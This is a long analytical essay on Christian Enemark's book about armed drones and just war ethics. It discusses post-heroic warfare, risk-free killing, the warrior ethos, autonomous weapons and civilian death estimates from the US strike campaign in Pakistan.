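# Christian Enemark's "Armed Drones and the Ethics of War" and the idea of post-heroic warfare

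## The book and the idea of post-heroic war

An armed drone is a reusable, remotely controlled aircraft that carries cameras and weapons and has no one on board. The United States has used armed drones in Afghanistan, Iraq, Pakistan, Libya, Yemen and Somalia, and in 2004 it began an undeclared campaign of strikes inside Pakistan. Christian Enemark's short book *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War: Military virtue in a post-heroic age* (2013) tries to judge this way of killing by the moral standards traditionally applied to war. Enemark asks when and how a state may use armed drones. Underlying this is the question of whether killing is still war if the person who kills runs no bodily risk, and whether that person is still a soldier in the full sense.

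When the book came out, Enemark was a Reader (a senior British academic rank, just below professor) in international politics at Aberystwyth University in Wales. He had moved there from the Australian National University, where, according to the career note in his submission on military drones, he had been Associate Professor of National Security Policy. Much of his other work concerns disease and biosecurity. *Professor Christian Enemark*, his profile at the University of Southampton, where he now works, lists *Disease and Security* (2007) as his first book and the drone book as his second. He had already written about the Pakistan campaign in a 2011 journal article. Routledge released the 160-page hardback in August 2013 with a copyright date of 2014, so other writers cite it as either Enemark (2013) or Enemark (2014).

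### Luttwak's post-heroic age

The term "post-heroic" in the book's subtitle comes from Edward Luttwak, a strategist and military historian, who set out the idea in two *Foreign Affairs* articles, "Toward Post-Heroic Warfare" (1995) and "A Post-Heroic Military Policy" (1996). He meant that countries had become much less willing to accept deaths on their own side. Luttwak recalled in UnHerd in 2024 that he had started from President Clinton's decision in 1993 to abandon Somalia after 18 American soldiers died in a failed raid. He thought the attitude extended beyond rich democracies. The Soviet Union gave up Afghanistan in 1989 after 14,453 of its soldiers had died there over almost a decade, although its generals had once accepted losses on that scale in a morning.

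Luttwak's explanation is demographic. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, he suggested that past wars drew on spare sons. One son worked the family's land, another might marry a woman with land of her own, and if a third or fourth died at war, the family grieved but survived. When most families have only one or two children, they have none to spare. Luttwak (2026) gives the current American fertility rate as 1.57 children per woman, below the 2.1 needed to keep a population level. He says he reached this explanation by ruling out straightforward political causes and a surge of pacifism, after which he "was left with biology". The strength of such an argument depends on how thoroughly it covers the alternatives, and Luttwak's list is short.

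Sebastian Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, borrows Luttwak's term but explains the origin of the attitude differently. He argues that Vietnam broke the national beliefs that had made sacrifice seem worthwhile, just as American society was becoming preoccupied with avoiding all kinds of risk. The armed forces then reorganized in response. They became an all-volunteer force in 1973, the Weinberger Doctrine of the 1980s treated public support for a war as dependent on low American casualties, and new weapons let them strike from further away. On Kaempf's account, the 1991 Gulf War was the first American war in which commanders made avoiding casualties a key operational aim from the start, and the 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo was the first with no American combat deaths.

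The two explanations have different consequences for an ethical argument. If small families are the cause, no government can do much about it. But if the cause is a series of decisions by generals and politicians who were worried about "what was perceived as a casualty-averse public", then leaders could decide differently. Kaempf's phrase leaves open whether that perception was right.

An obvious objection to the idea of post-heroic war is that the United States went on fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq for years. Kaempf reports that 1,961 American military personnel had died in Afghanistan and 4,422 in Iraq by August 2012. He replies that few Americans died in the invasions themselves: 40 soldiers in Afghanistan up to the end of March 2002, and 139 in Iraq up to President Bush's "Mission Accomplished" speech. He adds that even the later totals are low by historical standards. His reply seems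 too easy to me.

It covers the opening months but not the long occupations, which Americans sustained despite thousands of deaths. Aversion to casualties therefore seems to be a strong preference that governments sometimes override.

Enemark applies the term "post-heroic" to American air power. Routledge's summary of *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* attributes the post-heroic trend to political preferences for "air-powered management of strategic risks" and for keeping American personnel out of physical danger. Armed drones suit both preferences because they can watch and strike over long periods, and no crew dies when one crashes. Enemark contrasts drones with Second World War bombers, whose crews suffered heavy casualties.

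Post-heroic war is wider than drone warfare, though. Luttwak's example from 2026 is the American use of Tomahawk cruise missiles against Iran. American forces had fired 850 of them by 27 March of that year, at around $3 million each, when in his judgement ordinary bombs with cheap guidance kits would have done nearly all of the same work at very little risk to pilots. The sociologist Ulrich Bröckling notes that writers have often described armed drones as the model weapon of post-heroic warfare, but he doubts the label because he thinks appeals to heroism remain indispensable. If he is right, the danger to soldiers can fall sharply while talk of heroes continues much as before.

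### How a strike works

Most military drones carry no weapons. Enemark covers only the heavy ones, which NATO puts in Class III (over 600 kilograms), and his main example is the Predator. A round mounting under its nose, called the Ball, holds a daylight television camera, an infrared camera for night use, a radar device for seeing through cloud, smoke or dust, and a laser designator for marking targets.

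The Reaper is a larger aircraft of the same type. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* (2025) lists a payload of 3,750 pounds, a range of 1,150 miles, and weapons that include Hellfire missiles and several kinds of guided bomb. Its two crew members control it remotely. The pilot flies the aircraft and commands the mission, and the sensor operator, an enlisted airman, works the cameras and the laser. In this report, "drone operator" means either of them. A mission coordinator joins them when needed. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9 Reaper*, the crew normally works from the continental United States, while other personnel maintain the aircraft at bases abroad.

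Before a strike, the drone circles over a house or a road, sometimes for days, and sends video by satellite to a ground station. Enemark describes a console with a keyboard, a steering device like a joystick and three screens, which show the live video, technical data on the aircraft and a navigation map. Once the crew has permission to attack, the sensor operator holds a laser on the target and the pilot releases a missile, which steers towards the reflected light. The drone then stays to film the result or flies home for another mission. A cruise missile, by contrast, flies only once and cannot loiter for days beforehand.

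Drone operators need not be soldiers. Enemark opens with the 2009 strike that killed the Pakistani Taliban leader Baitullah Mehsud. The Central Intelligence Agency reportedly controlled the strike from almost 7,000 miles away, and Enemark thinks the operator was probably an agency officer or a contractor who had once served in the military.

### Just war principles

Enemark judges such strikes using the just war tradition, a body of moral thinking about when violence is permissible. He traces it to the fourth century, when Christianity became the official religion of the Roman Empire and Christian thinkers moved from strict pacifism towards accepting a right or duty to fight for a just cause. Augustine, Thomas Aquinas and Hugo Grotius developed the tradition, and secular versions now influence international law.

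The tradition has two strands. *Jus ad bellum* concerns the decision to go to war: whether the cause is just, whether a legitimate authority has made the decision, whether peaceful means have run out, and whether the expected good is worth the harm. *Jus in bello* concerns conduct once the fighting has begun. In *Drones over Pakistan*, Enemark (2011) stated three tests of conduct that are easy to apply to an air strike. Force must help to achieve a legitimate military objective. It must discriminate, meaning that attackers may target combatants but not civilians. It must also be proportionate, so that the harm is not excessive for the military benefit the attackers expect. A state can pass one set of tests and fail the other, as when its soldiers commit crimes in a just war.

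Enemark considers two critics of the tradition. Tony Burke objects that it tolerates the killing of innocent people so long as the killers follow the procedure. Jeff McMahan laments that once a situation is called "war", "our scruples vanish" and killing becomes a glorious achievement. Enemark answers McMahan that the tradition's principles put scruples into practice, since they forbid the deliberate killing of non-combatants and permit violence only for just causes. That is a fair answer about people who take the principles seriously. It is weaker against a government that uses the word "war" to gain the permission that comes with it, and Enemark himself calls "war" a political term of art that actors use to legitimise their violence. It therefore matters a good deal whether drone strikes should be called war.

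### What is new about drones

People who defend drones often say they are nothing new. They argue that armies have always wanted to kill from further away, and that the crossbow, gunpowder, the machine gun, the tank and the submarine all caused alarm in their day. Enemark gives three replies to this argument.

Enemark first argues that armed drones offer something new. A conventional aircraft can wait over a target, but its pilot is on board. A long-range missile needs no pilot, but it takes minutes to arrive. A drone operator can kill someone on the other side of the world almost instantly. Enemark calls this the first complete surmounting of physical limits of time and space in military affairs, and then, more cautiously, "more evolutionary than revolutionary". The second description is better, because the operator can strike quickly only when the aircraft is already overhead, and a Reaper,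 with a range of 1,150 miles, still has to take off from an airfield in the region. The change is that the operator can now do this from a place of safety.

His second reply is that "a moral concern need not be novel to be important". Saying that drones are only as bad as B-52 bombers does not justify drones, since the comparison might equally count against the B-52. This seems right, and it answers the "nothing new" defence without any claim about technology.

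The rest of the book depends on the third reply. Earlier weapons reduced the risk to the person using them. If drones remove it, Enemark says, "it is worth asking whether war is going on at all". It therefore matters again whether drones are new, because the question is worth asking only if there is a real difference between very little risk and none, and if drone operators face none.

He had put this more sharply while still writing the book, in an exchange on the website of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. Sam Roggeveen had argued there that drones continued military aviation's move, under way from the beginning, towards more accurate weapons and safer aircrew. Enemark replied that drones really were "as novel as we might think" and marked "a point of discontinuity", because people had still been at risk in the supposed precedents. The crews of Cold War missile silos went home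 after their shifts, but a Soviet strike could have obliterated them at work. Submarines can sink with all hands. Even in the Kosovo campaign, NATO lost people when two Apache helicopters crashed.

The line between heroic and post-heroic war is thin, and Kaempf and Enemark place the Kosovo bombing on different sides of it. Kaempf treats that campaign, flown fourteen years before Enemark's book and with pilots in the cockpits, as the culmination of a move away from mutual risk under way since the 1991 Gulf War. Enemark separates it from drone warfare because flying is itself dangerous. Whether drones are a break or a continuation therefore depends on whether the danger has to come from the enemy. The published introduction, which uses the words "evolutionary" and "if", is easier to defend than the blog post but commits Enemark to less.

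### The chapters and the thesis

After the introduction, the second chapter covers post-heroic war and armed drones. The third, on drones and the "war threshold", concerns the decision to use force, and the fourth concerns conduct in war, with Pakistan as its case. The fifth is about radical asymmetry and the moral equality of combatants, the view that soldiers on both sides have the same licence to kill each other, whichever side's cause is just. The sixth compares drone operators with the warrior ethos, the military ideal of courage, honour and duty. The seventh looks ahead to autonomous drones and what Enemark calls "post-human war", and the eighth concludes. This order creates a tension, because Enemark judges drone strikes by the rules of war in the third and fourth chapters before he discusses, in the fifth, the asymmetry that makes it doubtful whether they are war. One can read the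 two earlier chapters as conditional, assessing how well drone strikes meet the rules of war if they count as war.

Enemark's verdict on armed drones is mixed. According to Routledge's summary, they are in some respects welcome as "an ethically superior mode of warfare". But he also expects that as states keep using them, and use them more often, the problems will probably outnumber the solutions and the harm may outweigh the good. These views are compatible, because he can approve of a single careful strike and still worry about the effects of years of them. The worry is a forecast, however, and Enemark had little to base it on in 2013. He concedes in the introduction that there was no vast record of data on drones and that his assessments would sometimes have to be speculative, but he thought it better to make them before the technology was in wide use than to wait.

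## Enemark's case against killing without risk

Enemark's doubt that drone strikes are war comes from an argument about physical danger. Enemark gave a compact version of it in his 2012 post for the Lowy Institute. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument is this:

1. War is a potentially lethal contest, in which the people who use force on each side are in danger themselves.
2. Only someone who is prepared to die in return holds the moral licence to kill in war. Enemark calls this the warrior's "bargain".
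3. A drone operator far away kills without any physical risk.
4. So there is no contest between the operator and the person killed, and the killing cannot have the special moral standing that war can give.
5. Courage in the face of physical danger separates a warrior from every other kind of killer.
6. Killing from a safe place takes none of that courage.
7. So the drone operator lacks the mark of a warrior, and has a lower moral status.

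Step 4 is a conclusion about what counts as war, and step 7 is one about the soldier's character. Both depend on the premise that the operator runs no physical risk, but either could be true without the other.

A drone operator in Nevada who supports American infantry under fire in Afghanistan is plainly taking part in a war, since soldiers on both sides are dying, yet the operator needs no physical courage to do so. If strikes far from any battlefield are instead a kind of law enforcement, they are not war, but the operator's safety no longer counts against him or her, just as people do not think less of a police marksman who shoots a hostage-taker from a safe rooftop.

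The argument about war allows for an unequal fight. Enemark (2014), in *Drones, Risk, and Perpetual Force*, accepts that every army tries to put more danger on the enemy than on itself, and that the two sides are never perfectly matched. He borrows the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's comparison of war to two wrestlers, each trying to force the other to submit. One can be far stronger than the other, as long as both are wrestling. For this reason Enemark concentrates on Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, where drones do most of the killing, and leaves aside Afghanistan and Iraq, where they mainly support ground troops.

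*Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* uses the death of Baitullah Mehsud to illustrate killing without risk. Mehsud was lying on a roof, on an intravenous drip and having his legs massaged, when two missiles hit the house. Enemark's point is that Mehsud could not have harmed the operator at any moment. His helplessness during the strike proves little, since soldiers have often killed enemies who were asleep or unaware.

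### Why soldiers may kill each other

In ordinary life, it is murder to kill someone who has done you no wrong. Soldiers routinely do this to each other, and both law and most moral traditions permit it. Kaempf sets out an explanation based on the work of the American political theorist Michael Walzer. Soldiers fight because their leaders order them to, so they do not bear the blame if the war is unjust. Walzer calls this the moral equality of soldiers. On Kaempf's reading, opposing soldiers may kill each other because each is in danger from the other and so acts in self-defence. The same reasoning rules out killing civilians and prisoners, who threaten nobody. But if one side is in no danger, it can no longer claim self-defence.

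Walzer's principle gives Enemark less support than this suggests. According to *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, a review essay on Jeff McMahan's work, Walzer thinks that people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten the lives of others. The people they threaten need not include the person who kills them. Pakistan's government held Mehsud responsible for many suicide bombings in Afghanistan. If it was right, he threatened a great many people, and Walzer's principle would seem to let a soldier kill him even if he could not hit back at that soldier. Walzer did have misgivings about armed drones. But the phrase Enemark quotes from him in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, "dangerously tempting", expresses a worry about how readily states will use them.

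The demand that the killer be in danger comes more directly from the American legal scholar Paul Kahn and his essay *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry* (2015), by the philosopher Robert Mark Simpson, explains the paradox. A well-equipped state naturally tries to protect its own forces. The more it succeeds, the less its enemy threatens them, and the weaker its justification for killing that enemy becomes. Kahn concludes that without mutual risk, warfare must become policing, with different rules for using force and different institutions to control the decision to use it.

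The change would be drastic. In Simpson's comparison, soldiers at war may attack any enemy combatant, even one who poses no threat at that moment, while police may use force only against people they reasonably suspect of wrongdoing and may kill only to stop an imminent threat to someone's life. Police aim to arrest suspects and put them on trial.

Simpson sympathises with Kahn but doubts that policing is the right replacement. If the stronger state is the aggressor, Kahn would still treat it as the police, though it has no right to use force at all. If the weaker side is the aggressor and has gathered its fighters in a camp near the border, police could not bomb the camp. They would have to wait for the attack or go in and make arrests, and Simpson expects that more people would die. Going in would also endanger the stronger side's personnel, although Kahn required policing only because they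 were in no danger.

This last difficulty is especially serious for drones, because a drone cannot arrest anyone. A team sent into South Waziristan to arrest Mehsud would have faced armed resistance, which would have restored the mutual risk that Kahn thinks justifies war.

Jai Galliott reached a conclusion close to Kahn's by different reasoning. In *Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles and the Asymmetry Objection* (2012), he argues that beyond a certain level of asymmetry a state may lose its justification for going to war, leaving only some kind of policing. As Simpson explains the argument, war has to be a last resort, and a state with such large technological advantages will usually have some other way to deal with the aggression. Galliott's argument does not depend on the claim that soldiers earn their licence to kill by risking death, but it does require workable alternatives to war, which may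 not exist in a remote region that its own government barely controls.

Enemark does not accept that drone strikes are policing. He argues that a strike is a planned killing with no attempt at arrest or trial, carried out by a state that is at once victim, judge and executioner. So he thinks the strikes fit neither the rules of war nor those of policing, which leaves them without familiar restraints. The philosopher Tony Coady had argued that an attacker must still meet the moral standards of war when the target cannot fight back. Enemark finds it unreasonable to apply the rules of war to something that is not war. Coady's position looks safer, since it keeps the restraints in place while people argue about whether the strikes are war.

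### Whose risk counts

Kahn's claim about risk is part of a larger account of war. *War Between Corporate Subjects* (Kahn, 2015) describes war as a conflict between nations, in which a combatant's acts are not entirely his own and his death is a sacrifice for the nation. The enemy is faceless because nobody cares about his personal history. Kahn thinks this is why veterans from both sides of the Second World War can meet and have nothing to forgive each other for. He calls war "reciprocal acts of self-sacrifice" and writes that, figuratively, "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill".

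Targeted killing fits this account badly, because an operator may have watched one particular man for days. But the account also makes the operator's safety less important. If the war is between nations, a sacrifice by other members of the nation might be enough. Kahn says that a terrorist attack, once people perceive its message, turns the victim into "the sacrificial body of the state". By that standard, the United States has been at risk since September 2001 despite the safety of its drone operators.

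Kahn is also describing how people imagine war, and deriving a rule about who may kill from that description takes a further argument. His formula and Enemark's "bargain" both mention willingness to die, and a drone operator may be entirely willing to die if sent to the front. To conclude that drone strikes are not war, Enemark has to require actual danger, which is a stricter condition.

Some scholars say that the relevant threat is the one between whole armed forces. Enemark replied that armies do not face each other in the war on terror and that drones kill chosen individuals one at a time, so the relevant risk is to the individuals at either end of a strike. That reasonably describes the strikes in Yemen and Somalia, but it is less convincing for Pakistan, because American soldiers were fighting just across the border, where Mehsud was allegedly sending suicide bombers.

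Kaempf does apply the test to whole forces. He grants that war has hardly ever been symmetrical, and requires only that each side as a whole kills in self-defence. Under his version, a single safe operator is acceptable, but a war in which one side faces almost no danger is not, even if that side's pilots are in their cockpits.

Kahn also worried about how the weaker side would respond. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* quotes his warning that the unequal power of Western forces helps create the conditions for more terrorism. Fighters who cannot reach the people attacking them may turn on civilians instead. This prediction could be correct even if soldiers can have a right to kill without being in danger.

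### Courage and the warrior ethos

Enemark's conclusion about the soldier relies on the warrior ethos, which, according to an essay excerpted by RealClearReligion, consists of honour, duty, courage, loyalty and self-sacrifice. These values bind members of the armed forces to one another and to their society, and warriors have used them to distinguish themselves from "mere butchers". The essay separates permissible killing from admirable killing. An operator who follows every rule of war kills permissibly, but may do so without showing the qualities for which people cheer soldiers at parades.

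Enemark puts courage first among these qualities. He argues that the military is the only profession whose purpose involves both killing and being killed. Drone operators belong to it as "disembodied warriors", with their minds at war and their bodies safe at home. He calls this paradox confusing and potentially damaging, but does not explain in the post how the damage would come about. It might come from how the armed forces treat drone operators. Honouring them as warriors may make the honour mean less to soldiers who have been under fire, while refusing to do so creates a lower class of personnel who do much of the killing. Sparrow (2013), in *War without virtue?*, raises a similar worry about combat as a "desk job".

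The other harm Enemark sees is "dangerous derision" from people in the countries where the strikes happen. Small Wars Journal's *RPA Ethics* (RPA stands for remotely piloted aircraft) describes how America's adversaries persuade local people that the US Air Force is cowardly because its crews kill from Nevada, 7,000 miles away. This could matter a great deal to a campaign that depends on local cooperation.

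It is poor evidence about what operators deserve, though. Enemies have a strong motive to call them cowards, and contempt for people who kill from a distance is much older than aircraft. Kaempf cites the historian Victor Davis Hanson on Greek warriors who despised the archers and javelin throwers of the Persian armies, but the archers were still soldiers and the Greeks were at war with them.

Enemark's point about courage is also easier to accept if it is about the job rather than the person. Someone who flew combat missions over Iraq and now operates a Reaper has not become less brave, but the new job does not call for that kind of bravery. It may call for other kinds, such as the moral courage to refuse a doubtful order. Enemark later examined the moral injury that operators may suffer, which makes it harder to say that they risk nothing.

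### The exchange at the Lowy Institute

Enemark's post answered Sam Roggeveen, the editor of the institute's blog, who saw drones as a continuation of earlier military aviation. Two further posts followed.

In the first of these, Steve Weintz argued that distance had always been part of war. He accepted that closeness and accountability were once essential to settling a conflict satisfactorily, and said that Japan's elite cared enough about this to ban firearms for about three centuries. But he argued that the idea of professional armies fighting each other while sparing bystanders ended with the French Revolution, when a whole society mobilised for war. Weintz wrote that an enlisted drone operator now has the detachment from killing that a king or an admiral once had.

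The comparison with kings counts against Enemark, because rulers have ordered killing from safe palaces for centuries without anyone concluding that their wars were not wars. Enemark can answer that the people who killed for those rulers faced risk, whereas nobody on the American side of a drone strike does.

Weintz also cited the 1943 American killing of Admiral Yamamoto, the Japanese naval commander, as an effective assassination. That case fits Enemark's argument better, since American fighter pilots had to fly a dangerous mission to shoot down Yamamoto's plane. Weintz ended by saying that drones would bring war home everywhere. He speculated that pilots driving home to Las Vegas from Nellis Air Force Base might already have plainclothes police escorts, but said he did not know whether they did.

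Roggeveen then replied on the Lowy Institute's site that Weintz had said what he was going to say. He argued that if mutual risk is central to military virtue, anything that reduces risk undermines courage, including body armour, camouflage and the night-vision equipment that lets soldiers hide in the dark. Soldiers have always tried to make themselves safer and their enemies less safe. He quoted the film version of General Patton, who tells his men that wars are won by making the other side die for its country.

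Roggeveen also responded to the end of Enemark's post, which compared drone operators with Cold War missile crews, submariners and bomber crews. Enemark admitted there that such comparisons were not straightforward, and suggested that "at least a scintilla of physical risk" might separate warlike killing from other killing. Roggeveen took this as a sign that Enemark saw the weakness in his own argument. Roggeveen would not have required any risk, but he noted that drone operators do face some, because terrorists might target them. He ended by inviting readers to the Lowy Institute's *The Drones Are Coming* (2012), a public discussion on 19 September with the journalist Mark Corcoran and Andrew Croome, who wrote a novel about drone warfare.

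### Can a scintilla of risk carry the weight?

To answer the body-armour objection, Enemark has to choose between two views of risk. If a soldier's moral standing rises and falls with the danger he faces, then armour lowers it a little, and a reckless army has a better claim to kill than a careful one. If a soldier only has to be in some danger, armour doesn't lower his standing, but then the smallest risk is all that separates war from something else. By requiring only a "scintilla" of risk, Enemark tentatively commits himself to the second view.

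His examples, however, involve different sorts of danger. Missile crews and bomber crews faced danger from the enemy. But a submarine can sink because of a mechanical fault, and the two Apaches lost during the Kosovo campaign crashed because of a human error and a technical failure. A crew that drowns in an accident has not been in a contest with the people it was aiming at, so if accidents count, Enemark has given up his reason for requiring risk.

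Enemark tried to repair this in 2014. He now thought Kahn asked too much in requiring a threat from an opposing combatant. It was enough for the killer to run some risk intrinsic to the process of killing, such as the risk of being deep underwater or high in the air. This excluded the risk of a car crash on the way to the ground station. It also excluded terrorist retaliation against American civilians, which he acknowledged as a risk to the United States in the broadest sense. John Williams, in *Distant Intimacy*, supports the factual side of this distinction. He argues that the people whom drone operators target cannot in practice attack them, and that the work does not put operators in an inherently dangerous place, as it does the crews of aircraft, submarines and warships.

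Even so, Enemark's test draws the line in an odd place. If the Air Force moved an operator's console from a building in Nevada into an old aircraft circling above it, the operator would run a physical risk while killing. The missile, the target and the evidence against him would be the same, and the target would be no better able to fight back. Yet the strike might now qualify as war by Enemark's test. It is hard to see why the chance of engine failure over Nevada should help give anyone a licence to kill a man in Waziristan. Enemark could insist that the danger be a necessary part of the weapon and not an artificial addition, but then the licence would depend on whether engineers had found a safer way to do the same thing.

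Even a small risk can matter politically. Enemark recalls that President Clinton told Americans the Kosovo campaign was "not risk-free" and asked them to pray for the men and women taking part. The risk of losing even one pilot gives a leader a reason to hesitate, and drones remove that reason. This is a good argument that drones make force easier to start and continue, but it doesn't show that any particular strike falls outside war.

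The conclusion about courage is easier to defend, because courage comes in degrees and the argument doesn't require an exact point at which it disappears. A bomber crew over Germany needed a great deal of physical courage, a pilot high over Kosovo needed less, and a Reaper operator needs almost none. Roggeveen's objection doesn't affect this ranking. It is more doubtful that less courage means a lower moral status, since surgeons need less physical courage than firefighters and few people think worse of them for it.

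### Autonomous drones and "post-human war"

A remotely controlled drone still has a person who decides to fire. The Lowy Institute's *So, you're against drones?* contrasts these drones, which keep a human "in the loop", with lethal autonomous robots. *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* uses the term "post-human war", which implies that no human operator decides. If no human operator decides, the premises Enemark defended in 2012 have quite different consequences for war and for the soldier.

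Autonomy changes little about whether a drone strike counts as war. The remote operator was already safe, so removing the operator does not make the killing any less risky for the side that does it. If a Reaper strike is not war because only one side is in danger, neither is an autonomous strike. A battle between machines is more puzzling. *Drones and Robots* predicts that combatants will soon fight machines instead of other people. If both sides sent only machines, there would be a contest but no danger to anyone's life, so the battle would not meet Enemark's definition of war, which requires both.

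For the warrior ethos the change is much greater. A drone operator may not need courage, but can still have a sense of duty, and can hesitate. Enemark gives the example of a crew that calls off or delays a strike because a child wanders into view. Engineers could program a machine to do the same, but it would not be acting from honour or conscience. There would be nobody to admire or blame at the moment of killing. People would have to judge the commanders who sent the machine and its designers instead, who would have made their decisions before anyone knew who was going to die.

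*Drones and Robots* calls the moral arguments against fully autonomous weapons "pretty weak" and compares the new way of fighting with the huge battles of the past, with their terrible casualties. If autonomous weapons did kill far fewer people, that would be a strong point in their favour, and Enemark's concern for military virtue would seem minor by comparison. But the comparison with past battles is less helpful for a campaign like the one in Pakistan, where the alternative to a drone strike was never a battle on that scale.

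In his later book *Moralities of Drone Violence*, Enemark treats violence that humans hand over to artificial intelligence as a category of its own, alongside warfare and violent law enforcement. A separate category fits the problem better than asking whether such killing is war, since soldiers and police officers are both people who can answer for what they do.

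## Just war principles and targeted killing in Pakistan

If drone strikes do count as war, just war principles apply to them. The publisher's summary of *Armed Drones and the Ethics of War* describes these principles as a guard against unjust increases in the "incidence and lethality of armed conflict". Drones might affect incidence and lethality differently, because each strike could kill fewer bystanders than a bomber would while governments carry out many more strikes.

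### Going to war

Enemark worries that drones lower what his book calls the "war threshold". In 2023 he warned that they could make violence "excessively easy". He wrote that ease is not wrong in itself, since a state with a just cause may need to act fast.

Drones most obviously challenge the principle of last resort, which requires leaders to be reluctant to use force. Drones remove one source of that reluctance, the fear of losing a crew, so leaders may use force too soon and too often.

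The numbers from Pakistan fit this prediction. Fair (2014) reports nine strikes from 2004 to 2007, 33 in 2008, 53 in 2009 and 118 in 2010 in *Drones, spies, terrorists, and second-class citizenship in Pakistan*. But American frustration with Pakistan could also explain the rise. Bergen and Tiedemann (2009) write in *Revenge of the Drones* that by July 2008 Bush administration officials had tired of Pakistan's failure to deal with militants in the tribal areas along the Afghan border, where the planners of the 2005 London bombings had trained. The rise supports Enemark's worry only if Washington would have held back without drones, and it might have sent bombers or commandos instead.

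Libya is a clearer case for judging proper authority. In 2011 the United States sent armed Predators there to help protect civilians from their own government. The UN Security Council had authorised "all necessary measures" for that purpose, but President Obama decided that he did not need the consent of Congress. According to Enemark, Obama reasoned that deploying only drones, and no personnel, was unlikely to lead to an escalation that would harm American interests. Enemark objects that Congress lost its chance to accept, on behalf of the American people, the risk that Obama was wrong.

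That objection seems right. The safety of the crew is only one thing a legislature should consider before a country starts killing people abroad. If low risk excuses a president from asking for its approval, the legislature loses its check on force just when force is most tempting. Obama conceded in 2013 that the secrecy of drone strikes could shield a government from the scrutiny that sending troops invites.

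Libya is also the best counter-example to the general worry that leaders will enter bad wars because drones lower the risk. Governments often hesitate to risk their own soldiers to save foreigners from a massacre. Drones can arrive quickly and protect people from the air at low risk to those soldiers, so leaders might carry out a rescue they would otherwise have avoided.

The evidence on the proportionality of a whole war is also mixed. A state that can strike anywhere may drift into one conflict after another, but losing a drone is less provocative than losing a pilot. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that might have killed 150 people, and said that a person on board would have made a big difference. Enemark cites the political scientist Michael Boyle's opposing argument that a state may fly provocative missions because no pilot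 is in danger. Both arguments may be correct, in which case drones cause more incidents but make each one less dangerous.

### Watching before shooting

Drones have a clearer advantage in the conduct of war. Enemark (2023) quotes a member of a British crew who watched a man digging behind a building before sunrise. A soldier on the ground thought he was planting a bomb and began arranging permission for a strike. The crew disagreed and kept watching, and after an hour they saw that he had farm tools and was sowing a small patch of ground. Troops who thought the man was about to kill them might not have waited.

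The camera has limits, though. Pictures and commands sent by satellite can lag by several seconds, and Enemark thinks this is probably why a British strike in 2018 killed a civilian who rode his motorbike into the target area. More seriously, a clear picture does not establish who someone is. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed a misidentified aid worker and nine members of his family.

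This problem is worst in signature strikes. Fair explains that in what officials call a personality strike, the attackers must be highly certain of a particular person's identity and location. In a signature strike, they attack people whose behaviour matches a pattern, and may not know their names even afterwards. American officials have mentioned transporting weapons, handling explosives and "consorting with known militants" as suspicious behaviour. A militant's cousin or landlord, or an elder trying to negotiate a truce, could also be seen as consorting with militants.

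On 17 March 2011 missiles killed dozens of men at a meeting in Datta Khel, in North Waziristan. Some American officials told the journalist Mark Mazzetti that the strike had gone wrong, while others insisted that the men were senior militants. *Living Under Drones* (2012), by Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, investigated the strike in detail but, in Fair's view, presumed that all the dead were innocent, which she thinks may be impossible to establish.

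A signature strike can be discriminate, since someone firing a mortar is a fair target in war whether or not the operator knows his name. That depends on the signature, and Enemark argues that being male, of military age and in a suspicious place is not enough. Shima Keene made the same point in a 2015 monograph for the U.S. Army War College, arguing that precision is of little benefit if the definition of a target includes civilians. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Pakistan*, a strike log from a London non-profit, describes a case that is even harder to defend. On 16 May 2009 drones hit a group of militants and then, about 12 minutes later, the people recovering the bodies. The Bureau's researchers identified four of the dead rescuers as Taliban and nine as civilians.

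### "Drones over Pakistan"

In his 2011 article, Enemark applied the three tests of military benefit, discrimination and proportionality to the Pakistan campaign. He concluded that the evidence was too "murky" to show whether the strikes were just. He argued that continuing doubt was itself harmful because it weakened international norms on the use of force and America's reputation as their champion. He therefore thought the United States should either refrain from the strikes or explain publicly how they passed the three tests.

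This rightly puts the burden of proof on the government, because it does the killing and holds the videos and intelligence files. There is a good case for keeping sources secret. After a strike in March 2009, according to the Bureau's log, militants tortured and beheaded a local man they accused of spying, and full disclosure could have exposed informants to the same treatment. But Washington could have published its death counts and its definition of a civilian without naming anyone.

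Much of the secrecy came from a 2004 bargain that Fair describes, drawing on Mazzetti. Pakistan's intelligence service let the CIA use the country's airspace on condition that the flights remained covert, and Pakistan would take the credit for a strike or say nothing. President Musharraf thought this would be easy to keep up, because "In Pakistan, things fall out of the sky all the time". An honest public explanation would therefore have embarrassed both governments. The arrangement also harmed families in the tribal areas. The United States routinely offered apologies and compensation for civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan but, as Fair points out, had no means of even recognising such deaths in Pakistan.

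### Counting the dead

Estimates of civilian deaths varied widely. In 2009 the counterinsurgency experts David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum wrote that drones had killed about 700 civilians, or 50 for every militant, which implies only 14 dead militants. A report in the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* reached 140 civilians per militant by dividing 700 by five dead leaders. Both calculations seem to have left out ordinary fighters. The Jamestown Foundation's *New Light on the Accuracy of the CIA’s Predator Drone Campaign* points out that Pakistani newspapers' own reports of individual strikes described most of the dead as militants or suspected militants.

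Bergen and Tiedemann used reports from major news organisations to count 82 strikes between 2006 and October 2009. By their count, the strikes killed 750 to 1,000 people, of whom 250 to 320, or about a third, appeared to be civilians. The *Long War Journal*, an American blog that tracks militant groups, put the civilian share at 10 per cent. Such counts depend on what reporters heard from militants, who had reason to describe all the dead as civilians, and from officials, who had reason to describe them all as militants.

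A leaked Pakistani government document offers a partial check on these estimates, because local officials compiled it for internal use. According to Woods (2013), it lists 746 people killed between 2006 and 2009, of whom at least 147 and perhaps 220 were civilians. That is 20 to 29 per cent, closer to Bergen and Tiedemann's figure than to either extreme.

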